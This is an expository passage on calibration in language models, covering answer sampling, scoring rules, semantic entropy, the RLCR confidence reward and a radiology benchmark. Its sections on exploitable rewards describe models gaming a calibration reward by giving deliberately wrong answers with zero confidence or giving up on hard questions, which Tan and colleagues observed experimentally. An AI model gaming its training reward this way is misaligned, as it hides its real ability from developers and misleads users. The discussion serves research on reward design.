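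After the researcher groups the replies by meaning, the shares are 0.6 for tungsten (including wolfram), 0.3 for tantalum and 0.1 for rhenium. Tungsten is the plurality answer, so its share of 0.6 becomes the forecast probability that it matches the key. It does match, so the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Grouping by spelling would have given a forecast of 0.4 and a score of 0.36.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran this procedure on a large scale. They took up to 10,000 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and drew 50 replies to each question. Each prompt opened with five worked examples, which gave base models a pattern to continue.

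The grouping had two stages. For bare answers and mathematics, a program extracted the final answer and removed differences in case and spacing. For full sentences, another language model, Qwen3-14B, cut the reply down to a short answer. On the trivia sets, the same model then judged which short answers meant the same thing, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as the same answer. Merging too many answers makes the tested model look more certain than it is, and merging too few does the opposite. The grouping rule is therefore part of the forecasting procedure, and a different rule can give a different calibration error from the same replies.

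Grouping also makes the forecast less sensitive to phrasing. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a model that assesses a patient and assigns a probability of 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". With a reworded prompt, the figures might be 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. Dixon adds that this 0.60 is still only the probability that the model uses one of these phrases. In the example, comparison with cases whose outcome is known might turn it into a 51% chance that the patient's condition is actually urgent.

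### One attempt and the plurality answer

Reading a share of 0.6 as "the model has a 60% chance of being right" is ambiguous. It could mean that a single attempt is right or that the plurality answer is right, and these events can have very different probabilities.

If a model solves each problem in a set correctly on 70% of its attempts, and its mistakes are spread over many wrong numbers, then about 35 of 50 attempts at one problem will give the right number, and no wrong number will get more than a few votes. Across the set, 70% of the attempts are right, but the plurality answer (the one given most often) is right nearly 100% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 is therefore perfectly calibrated for the next attempt but about 30 points too low for the plurality answer, where its Brier score is 0.09, compared with almost zero for a forecast of 1. So a split vote counts as underconfidence when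 the plurality answer is nearly always correct.

The two probabilities differ even if each answer's share of the replies equals its chance of being correct. Suppose tungsten, tantalum and rhenium have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The plurality answer, tungsten, is then right with probability 0.6. To find the probability that a randomly picked reply is right, we multiply the chance that the model gives each answer by the chance that the answer is correct, then add the results, which gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Someone who asks once therefore has a 46% chance of getting the right answer, which rises to 60% if they ask many times and take a vote, a common technique known as self-consistency.

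### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the usual loss for next-token training is the negative of the log score, a proper scoring rule. The log scores of the tokens add up to the log score of the whole passage, so training in effect scores a base model as a forecaster of text, even though nobody trains it to judge its own answers.

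No model gets the probability of every possible text right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model may still assign the right combined probability to all the wordings of its most likely answer.

Imagine a model that is miscalibrated in a simple way. On all the questions where it puts 70% on its likeliest answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. There is an easy repair. On those questions, multiply the probability of every wording of the likeliest answer by 6/7, and multiply the probability of everything else by 4/3. The 70% becomes 60%, the remaining 30% becomes 40%, and the wordings keep their proportions within each group. Considering only whether the likeliest answer is right, the average log score changes as follows:

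before: 0.6 × ln(0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.3) = −0.696

after: 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4) = −0.673

The repair improves the very score that training maximises. If training has already found all the easy improvements, this kind of miscalibration can't remain.

However, the repair has to be easy for a system that writes one token at a time. To make "tungsten" less likely by the right amount, the network has to predict from the question alone how likely it is to answer "tungsten", though it doesn't need to identify the correct answer. That prediction is plausible for a question about an element, whether the reply is one word or a full sentence. It is much less plausible for a problem that takes ten lines of working, because the final number depends on lines the model hasn't written yet.

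Nakkiran and colleagues call this whole mechanism a conjecture, and they prove only parts of it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its plurality answers exactly when no repair of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove that the repair takes little extra computation for a model that can predict its own answers, but not that training will find it. They assume, with only partial support from theory, that training leaves no easy improvement unused.

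The conjecture also covers only the plurality answer, so it does not imply that answers with a 30% share are right 30% of the time. And it applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture on base models and their instruction-tuned versions from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, on the mathematics sets, after a chain of thought. The researchers computed a separate calibration error for each of more than 650 evaluations.

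Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case. This held on all four sets, for short answers and full sentences, and even for models with under a billion parameters. Calibration did not visibly depend on accuracy either. A small model gets few SimpleQA questions right, but its replies vary widely, so each answer's share is low too. SimpleQA's filter against easy questions may also have handicapped these models less, because it used replies from OpenAI's models.

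Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find out which part of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a second version also trained to imitate example replies with the ordinary next-token loss, and a third that had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The comparison covers a single model family, but it suggests that the loss function was responsible rather than instruction-following as such.

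Rewards would have this effect because they favor always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose again that the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 match the chances of being correct, and that training gives one point for each right answer. Answering in those proportions scores 0.46 points on average, while answering "tungsten" every time scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the share of tungsten toward 1, although its chance of being right is still 0.6. Ordinary exam marking has the same effect on students. Reward-based training doesn't have to end this way, though. OpenAI trained o1-preview with rewards, and its answer frequencies on SimpleQA roughly matched its accuracy.

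Chain of thought worsened calibration on both mathematics sets. The base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their plurality answer was almost always correct but had only a modest share of the samples. The tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The same base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause.

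Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Doing this for all three styles of reply gave 15 comparisons. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. However, the comparisons are not fully independent evidence, since five of the six poor predictions came from chain of thought, which was already known to cause poor calibration. The sixth is more informative because it occurred without chain of thought, when the smallest model answered in sentences, and the model was poorly calibrated there too.

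Cruz and colleagues found large calibration errors in base models that had to guess a person's income bracket from census facts, so base training doesn't guarantee good calibration. Those prompts may be too unlike ordinary text for the argument to apply. The larger limitation is that few people use the kind of model for which the result is favourable, because commercial chatbots have gone through reward-based training and many reason before they answer.

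### How many samples are enough

A share from ten replies is only an estimate of the share that the researcher would get from endless replies. Call that long-run share p, and suppose that the researcher chose the answer in advance, for instance by deciding to track "tungsten". With k replies, the observed share averages p and has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, so

expected Brier score = (p − y)² + p(1 − p)/k

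With p = 0.6 and k = 10, the extra term is 0.24/10 = 0.024, whether or not tungsten is the right answer. That is large enough to reverse the ranking of two good models. A researcher can correct for it by subtracting s(1 − s)/(k − 1), where s is the observed share, because this equals the extra term on average.

Researchers usually pick the most common answer after drawing the replies, then report its share of those same replies. This biases the share upward, because an answer is more likely to be the most common in a batch where it happened to appear more often than usual. If a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability, the more common one in a batch of ten replies has an average share of 62%.

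If the correct answer has a long-run share of 5%, ten replies will miss it about 60% of the time. Its forecast probability is then zero, and if the researcher scores the probability given to the correct answer, the log score is minus infinity. The same happens if all ten replies agree on a wrong answer, since "some other answer" then has a probability of zero. The Brier score is safer because its penalty can't exceed 1. To use the log score, a researcher has to reserve some probability for answers that didn't come up, for example by adding one imaginary reply for the plurality answer and one against it, which changes ten out of ten to 11/12. The researcher should choose the size of this adjustment before looking at the answer key.

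| Replies per question | Noise added to the expected Brier score (p = 0.6) | Average top share when two answers are tied | Chance of missing an answer with a 5% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.024 | 62% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 56% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 54% | 0.6% |

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compare the inflated top share to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. To correct it, they use half of the replies to find the most common answer and the other half to measure its share. When the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the measured share is 50% on average, as it should be.

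The held-out share has the opposite error: it is too low on average. If the long-run shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the less common answer leads in a half of 25 replies about 15% of the time, and the average held-out share is 0.57. Counting all 50 replies together would give about 0.605, which is closer to 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true share as replies accumulate, and that the held-out version is more accurate only when the top two answers are nearly tied. With 50 replies, the gap must be less than about nine percentage points. When a model is overconfident, the held-out version gives a lower calibration error over a much wider range of gaps, but partly because it understates the share.

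They tried both methods on five commercial models with 50 replies per question. The sets were SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. As they increased the number of replies from 10 to 50, the two calibration errors approached each other from opposite sides, as the theory predicts. These are the SimpleQA results:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, share of all 50 replies | Calibration error, held-out share |
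| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 61% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 23% | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Holding out half the replies lowered the error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.005 to 0.02. The remaining errors are many times larger, so sampling noise accounts for little of the error at 50 replies. Most of it comes from models repeating the same answer far more often than they are right. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common SimpleQA answer 84% of the time on average but was right on 48% of the questions. Its written percentages were better calibrated than its answer frequencies, while the frequencies were better calibrated for the other four models on this set. The comparison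 slightly favours the frequencies because the researchers counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident.

### Temperature

The randomness of the replies depends on a setting, the temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each token with the probability that it computed. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the shares:

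| Answer | Temperature 1 | Squared | Temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tungsten | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Rhenium | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model and its plurality answer are the same, but the forecast has risen from 0.6 to 0.78. The Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.05 if tungsten is right and worsens from 0.36 to 0.61 if it is wrong. As the temperature approaches zero, every forecast approaches 1.

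When an answer has more than one wording, the effect of temperature depends on how the answer's probability is divided among the wordings. Suppose the 0.6 for tungsten consists of 0.4 for "tungsten" and 0.2 for "wolfram", each a single token. A temperature of 0.5 squares these separately, so their combined share is 0.67 instead of 0.78. A researcher therefore can't convert measured shares from one temperature to another without the probabilities of the individual wordings.

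For a base model, temperature 1 is the natural choice because it reproduces the probabilities that the training loss scored. That reason no longer applies after reward-based training. One could instead choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers and use it on new questions, but the temperature would then be a fitted part of the forecasting procedure.

### Semantic entropy

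Much of the interest in grouping replies by meaning comes from an attempt to catch errors, not to produce forecasts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted a warning sign for answers that a model makes up, and one that would work on questions to which the user doesn't know the answer. They sampled several replies, grouped them by meaning, and measured how spread out the groups were:

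semantic entropy = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

where p_i is the share of group i. If all the replies agree, the entropy is zero. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90, and ten replies with ten different meanings give 2.30.

A high value suggests that the answer is arbitrary, but semantic entropy isn't a probability of being right. It can exceed 1, and it describes the whole spread of replies instead of the chance of any one event, so it can't serve as q in (q − y)². It also doesn't determine the plurality share. Two answers with 50% each have an entropy of 0.69. One answer with 70% and six others with 5% each have an entropy of 1.15, so the case with the stronger leading answer looks more uncertain. To get a forecast, a researcher would have to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy on questions with known answers, then use those frequencies for new questions.

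Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it each time, so the entropy will be close to zero.

### Repeating a wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 replies, its forecast for that answer is 0.95 and its Brier score is 0.90. A thousand more replies would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats the answer. Wang and colleagues describe this long-run share as "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". Repeating the same prompt can't expose such an error, though a reworded or logically related question sometimes can.

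*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how common this is. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 replies per question from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions with four options. The last column gives the score for using the model's overall accuracy as the probability that each answer is correct.

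| Model on GPQA Diamond | Average share of the plurality answer | Accuracy of the plurality answer | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 80% | 52% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Every model did worse than its constant forecast. The largest model gave the most consistent answers and had the worst score. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and its plurality answer was wrong in 48% of those. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 again had an average share of 89% and was right 48% of the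 time.

Chain of thought reduced GPT-4.1 mini's initial overconfidence. It raised accuracy by six points and left the average share almost unchanged, so the gap between them shrank. This need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose explanation concerns base models, which start out calibrated and can lose that calibration.

Reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without a chain of thought from the same network. He drew eight replies per problem and calculated how often two wrong replies to the same problem coincide:

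collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong replies and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If six replies are wrong and four of those agree, while the other two are each different, the index is 12/30 = 0.4. With reasoning switched on, the average index rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both sizes. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it went from 0.30 to 0.49.

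A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the index might have risen only because the model still gets a different sort of problem wrong. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The most common answer is therefore wrong less often with reasoning, but when it is wrong, the replies are less divided.

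Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, because an error repeated in every reply has an entropy of zero. Right answers sometimes come with a few stray replies, which gives them a higher entropy than the error. Althoubi reports a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 replies per question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. When a right answer was compared with a varying error, the error had the higher entropy 88% of the time. For repeated errors the figure was 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

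Unanimous replies amount to a forecast of 100%, but how often they are wrong varies by model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test on financial questions with eight extra replies per question. Qwen3-8B's replies were unanimous for 82% of its answers, and 19% of all its answers were both unanimous and wrong, so about 23% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unanimous for 36% of its answers, and 5% of all its answers were both unanimous and wrong, so about 14% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

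With an answer key, one can replace the shares with measured frequencies of correct answers. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time when at least 80% of its replies agreed and, by subtraction, about 35% of the time otherwise. Using those two figures as forecasts would cut its Brier score on the same questions from 0.42 to about 0.244 and remove nearly all of the calibration error, but the constant forecast of 48% already scores 0.250. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, the two frequencies are 72% and about 38%, and the score would be about 0.215, against 0.244 for the constant forecast, so agreement among its replies is a better guide to which answers to trust.

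## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

A researcher with an answer key can correct a model's probabilities after training by replacing answer frequencies with measured success rates. A developer can also use the key during training, by asking the model for a confidence with each answer and rewarding a good score. The scored event is then "this answer is correct", so a model that writes its own answer also determines the event. Unlike a weather forecaster asked about tomorrow's rain, it can switch to an event that is easier to predict.

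Suppose the model assigns the following probabilities to the possible answers to the question about atomic number 74, and its stated confidence in each answer equals that probability. Under these probabilities, an answer with probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p).

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tungsten | 0.6 | 0.24 |
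| Tantalum | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Rhenium | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Banana | 0 | 0 |

If training rewards only the Brier score, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana", with 0% confidence. "Tantalum" also has a better expected score than "tungsten", because the model is more confident that tantalum is wrong than that tungsten is right. The Brier score is still proper, because honest confidence gives the best expected score for any given answer. But being proper concerns only the probability assigned to an event, not the choice of event.

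### Correctness minus squared error

The obvious remedy is to pay for right answers as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the Brier score from it:

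reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At 80% confidence, that is 0.96 or −0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average score is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. Tungsten now scores 0.36 on average, tantalum 0.09, rhenium 0.01 and banana 0, which is the order a user would want.

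The guarantee applies to a model that already states honest confidences. The expected reward, q(2p − q), is negative when the stated confidence q is more than twice the chance p of being right. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 90% therefore averages −0.09, and would do better answering "banana" with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Keeping its answer and lowering its confidence to 40% would earn more, 0.16, but the formula alone can't tell us which change training will produce first. RLCR also gives little reward for progress on hard questions. If confidence is honest, raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

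The choice of scoring rule matters too. If the log score replaces the squared error, an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns, on average,

0.6 + 0.6 × ln(0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4) = −0.07

while "banana, 0%" still earns exactly zero. With this reward, nonsense pays better than the best available answer whenever that answer's chance of being right is below about 65%.

At low confidence, the log version can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. An answer marked 1% scores 1 + ln(0.01) = −3.6 if it is right and ln(0.99) = −0.01 if it is wrong. Under RLCR, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong answer with the same confidence q, so being right never lowers the score. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other proper scoring rules if the penalties are bounded and the bonus for a right answer is large enough. A developer who prefers the log score could, for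 example, restrict confidence to between 1% and 99% and add at least ln(99), or 4.6 points, for each right answer.

### Results on factual and mathematical questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both necessary paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had good reason to be surer of some answers than others. The model reasoned, gave an answer, analyzed its uncertainty in writing, and then stated its confidence. A program marked an answer right only if it matched the reference answer word for word.

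They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with training a second model to judge the correctness-only model's answers. They also tested all of these on six other sets of questions in mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA Brier score | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, Brier score |
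| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second row has the scores expected from a model that writes "100%" after every answer. The model was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time elsewhere, and its calibration errors and Brier scores equal those error rates. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point.

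Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from stating lower confidence overall. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.235, which is most of the way from 0.37 to 0.21. The remaining 0.025 comes from tending to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. RLCR's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. The correctness-only model's token probabilities did slightly better, at 72%, but they were far too high to use as forecasts.

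On the other six sets, RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 is less than half that of correctness-only training, but it is still large.

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, and RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. In a variant, they first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside mathematics dropped sharply.

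In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics experiment on three models and found a larger negative effect. In the table, "elsewhere" means six sets of factual and reasoning questions.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy, correctness only | Mathematics accuracy, RLCR | Mathematics calibration error, correctness only → RLCR | Calibration error elsewhere, correctness only → RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
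| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |

The Llama model lost more than seven points of accuracy in mathematics. The small reward for progress on hard problems may be part of the reason, though nobody has isolated its effect. But outside mathematics, RLCR led to higher accuracy than correctness-only training for two of the three models.

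Lee and Lee propose a remedy in which the model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. They subtract two more penalties from the RLCR reward, each with an adjustable weight. The penalty for a right answer is the squared gap between the two confidences, and the penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the confidence in the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of it for the Llama model. It also lowered the calibration error further, to 0.16 and 0.19 outside mathematics.

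However, the new reward is no longer proper. If both weights are 1 and the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. The reward always favors understating confidence, though less so with smaller weights. Since the models were overconfident, generally lowering their stated confidence would reduce the measured calibration error even if they had become no better at judging their answers.

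A developer can avoid the answer-choice problem by using one model to answer and another to state the confidence, as in the third row of the first table. The second model can't change the answer, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to train it, and the first model keeps its full accuracy. Within the training domain, this method worked about as well as RLCR in both studies, and for Qwen3-8B it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. However, it needs a second network, and its Brier scores were somewhat worse than RLCR's on unfamiliar questions.

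### Credit for "I don't know"

Some tests ask for a decision instead of a percentage. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same zero as a blank. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and then scoring it as follows: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of

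p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% an error costs 1 point, with 75% it costs 3, and with 90% it costs 9.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. The test covers commercial products that look up documents before they answer, and it doesn't tell them about the penalty. It therefore measures how cautious the products are as sold. A product that answers at 60% confidence loses points on average, but it may be perfectly calibrated and built for users who prefer a likely answer to none.

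Even when the model knows the threshold, its decision whether to answer carries much less information than a percentage. An answer at t = 0.8 shows only that the model's confidence was above 80%, if it followed the rule. Asking the same question at many thresholds would show where the model stops answering. Combining the scores from all those thresholds gives the RLCR reward.

To see this, multiply the score by 1 − t. At each threshold, the penalty keeps its size relative to the reward, so the best decision doesn't change:

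right: 1 − t; wrong: −t; "I don't know": 0

A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q and declines at every threshold above it. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 then gives:

right: ∫ (1 − t) dt from 0 to q = q − q²/2

wrong: −∫ t dt from 0 to q = −q²/2

Doubling these amounts gives the two RLCR rewards, 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Writing "60%" under RLCR is therefore equivalent to answering every quiz whose threshold is below 60% and declining the rest. This also explains why a model gains nothing from nonsense, since declining every quiz scores zero.

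*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves the same identity and reports an experiment on the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version learned from rewards to follow a threshold given in the prompt. An RLCR version stated a confidence, and a separate rule replaced its answer with an abstention if that confidence was below the threshold. Both abstained more often as the threshold rose, whereas a model trained on correctness alone hardly changed its behaviour. A stated confidence is more convenient for a user who doesn't know the threshold in advance, because one reply works for every threshold.

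### Rewards that a model can exploit

Kalai's original score, without the factor of 1 − t, can be averaged in the same way. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that with any non-negative weights on the thresholds, provided their total is finite, the reward never favours a deliberately wrong answer. With equal weights, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, yet an honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns 0.23 on average. The problem with the earlier log reward was therefore that right answers with low confidence earned less than wrong ones, not that it used a logarithm.

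Tan and colleagues call a reward exploitable if a model can gain by answering some questions wrongly on purpose, or by abstaining, in order to look well calibrated. They give three conditions for avoiding this:

- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- For any chance of being right, stating that chance earns the most on average.
- The average earned by an honest answer rises with its chance of being right.

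The Brier score on its own satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. RLCR satisfies all three, but would not if the squared error had any larger weight. If a developer doubles that weight to emphasize calibration, an honest answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would get a higher reward on those questions by answering "Banana, 0%" than by making an honest attempt.

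A reward that can be exploited in theory may still be harmless in practice. If the log term has a tenth of its usual weight, a nonsense answer gets a higher expected reward only when the best answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. This hardly matters for a model that states its confidence in whole percentages.

Models trained with exploitable rewards may not learn to exploit them. Damani and colleagues also tried such rewards and, according to Tan and colleagues, found no clear evidence of exploitation when a model learned correctness and calibration together on realistic questions. Tan and colleagues did find exploitation in experiments with HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The models gave up on some questions and still tried to answer others. This selective exploitation is hard to spot in an average, because a model that abandons its hardest questions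 loses little accuracy and gets a better Brier score. The rewards that met the three conditions resisted exploitation.

Rewards that meet all the conditions can still produce different confidences, because they differ in how much a mistake costs. Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Reward | Average loss from stating 80% | Average loss from stating 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
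| Equal weights on all thresholds | 0.077 | 0.038 |

A model that can't work out the exact probability has reason to err in the direction that the reward penalizes less. With equal weights, that means stating too low a confidence. Tan and colleagues built a range of rewards, from ones that tolerate overconfidence to ones that tolerate underconfidence, and found that the trained models tended to differ from one another in the expected direction. A developer can use this to make a medical assistant cautious, for example, while keeping a proper scoring rule. But when two such models differ in calibration, part of the difference comes from the reward and may have little to do with the models' abilities.

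### Testing radiology models with five levels of confidence

The same checks apply to tests that combine answers and confidence in a single score. RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, asks models to diagnose 200 cases from medical images. For each case, a model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". A right diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns zero, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

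The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy but not the highest combined score. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. The open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

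Whether a scale like this is proper depends on the points for the middle levels. Suppose that a level worth m points adds m for a right diagnosis and subtracts m for a wrong one. A diagnosis with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of m(2p − 1). If p is above one half, the best choice is the highest level, and if it is below one half, the best choice is "I don't know" or a level worth nothing. A model that is 60% sure would therefore maximize its expected score by reporting full confidence. The five levels would reduce to a single threshold at 50%, and using the middle levels honestly would lower the expected score.

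Matching points at the top level alone do no harm. Adding up the threshold scores from the previous section, with thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and multiplying by five gives a proper scale that also has +10 and −10 at the top:

| Confidence level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 20% |
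| 1 | +4 | −1 | 20% to 40% |
| 2 | +7 | −3 | 40% to 60% |
| 3 | +9 | −6 | 60% to 80% |
| 4 | +10 | −10 | above 80% |

Going from level 3 to level 4, for instance, adds one point if the diagnosis is right and subtracts four more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. With each level, the added gain shrinks and the added loss grows, which can't happen on a scale that adds and subtracts the same number of points at each level. The instructions also have to tell whoever takes the test how many points each level adds or subtracts. Otherwise, a radiologist who uses "3" to mean "fairly sure" and a model that uses it to mean "75%" are using different scales.

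Even on a proper scale, models that behave very differently can get the same total. A model that diagnoses all 200 cases at full confidence, with 138 right and 62 wrong, scores 1,380 − 620 = 760 points. A model that gets 76 cases right at full confidence and declines the other 124 also scores 760, with no misdiagnoses. RadLE 2.0 helps distinguish such models by also publishing accuracy and a separate index of how well each model hands uncertain cases over to a human. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on that index.

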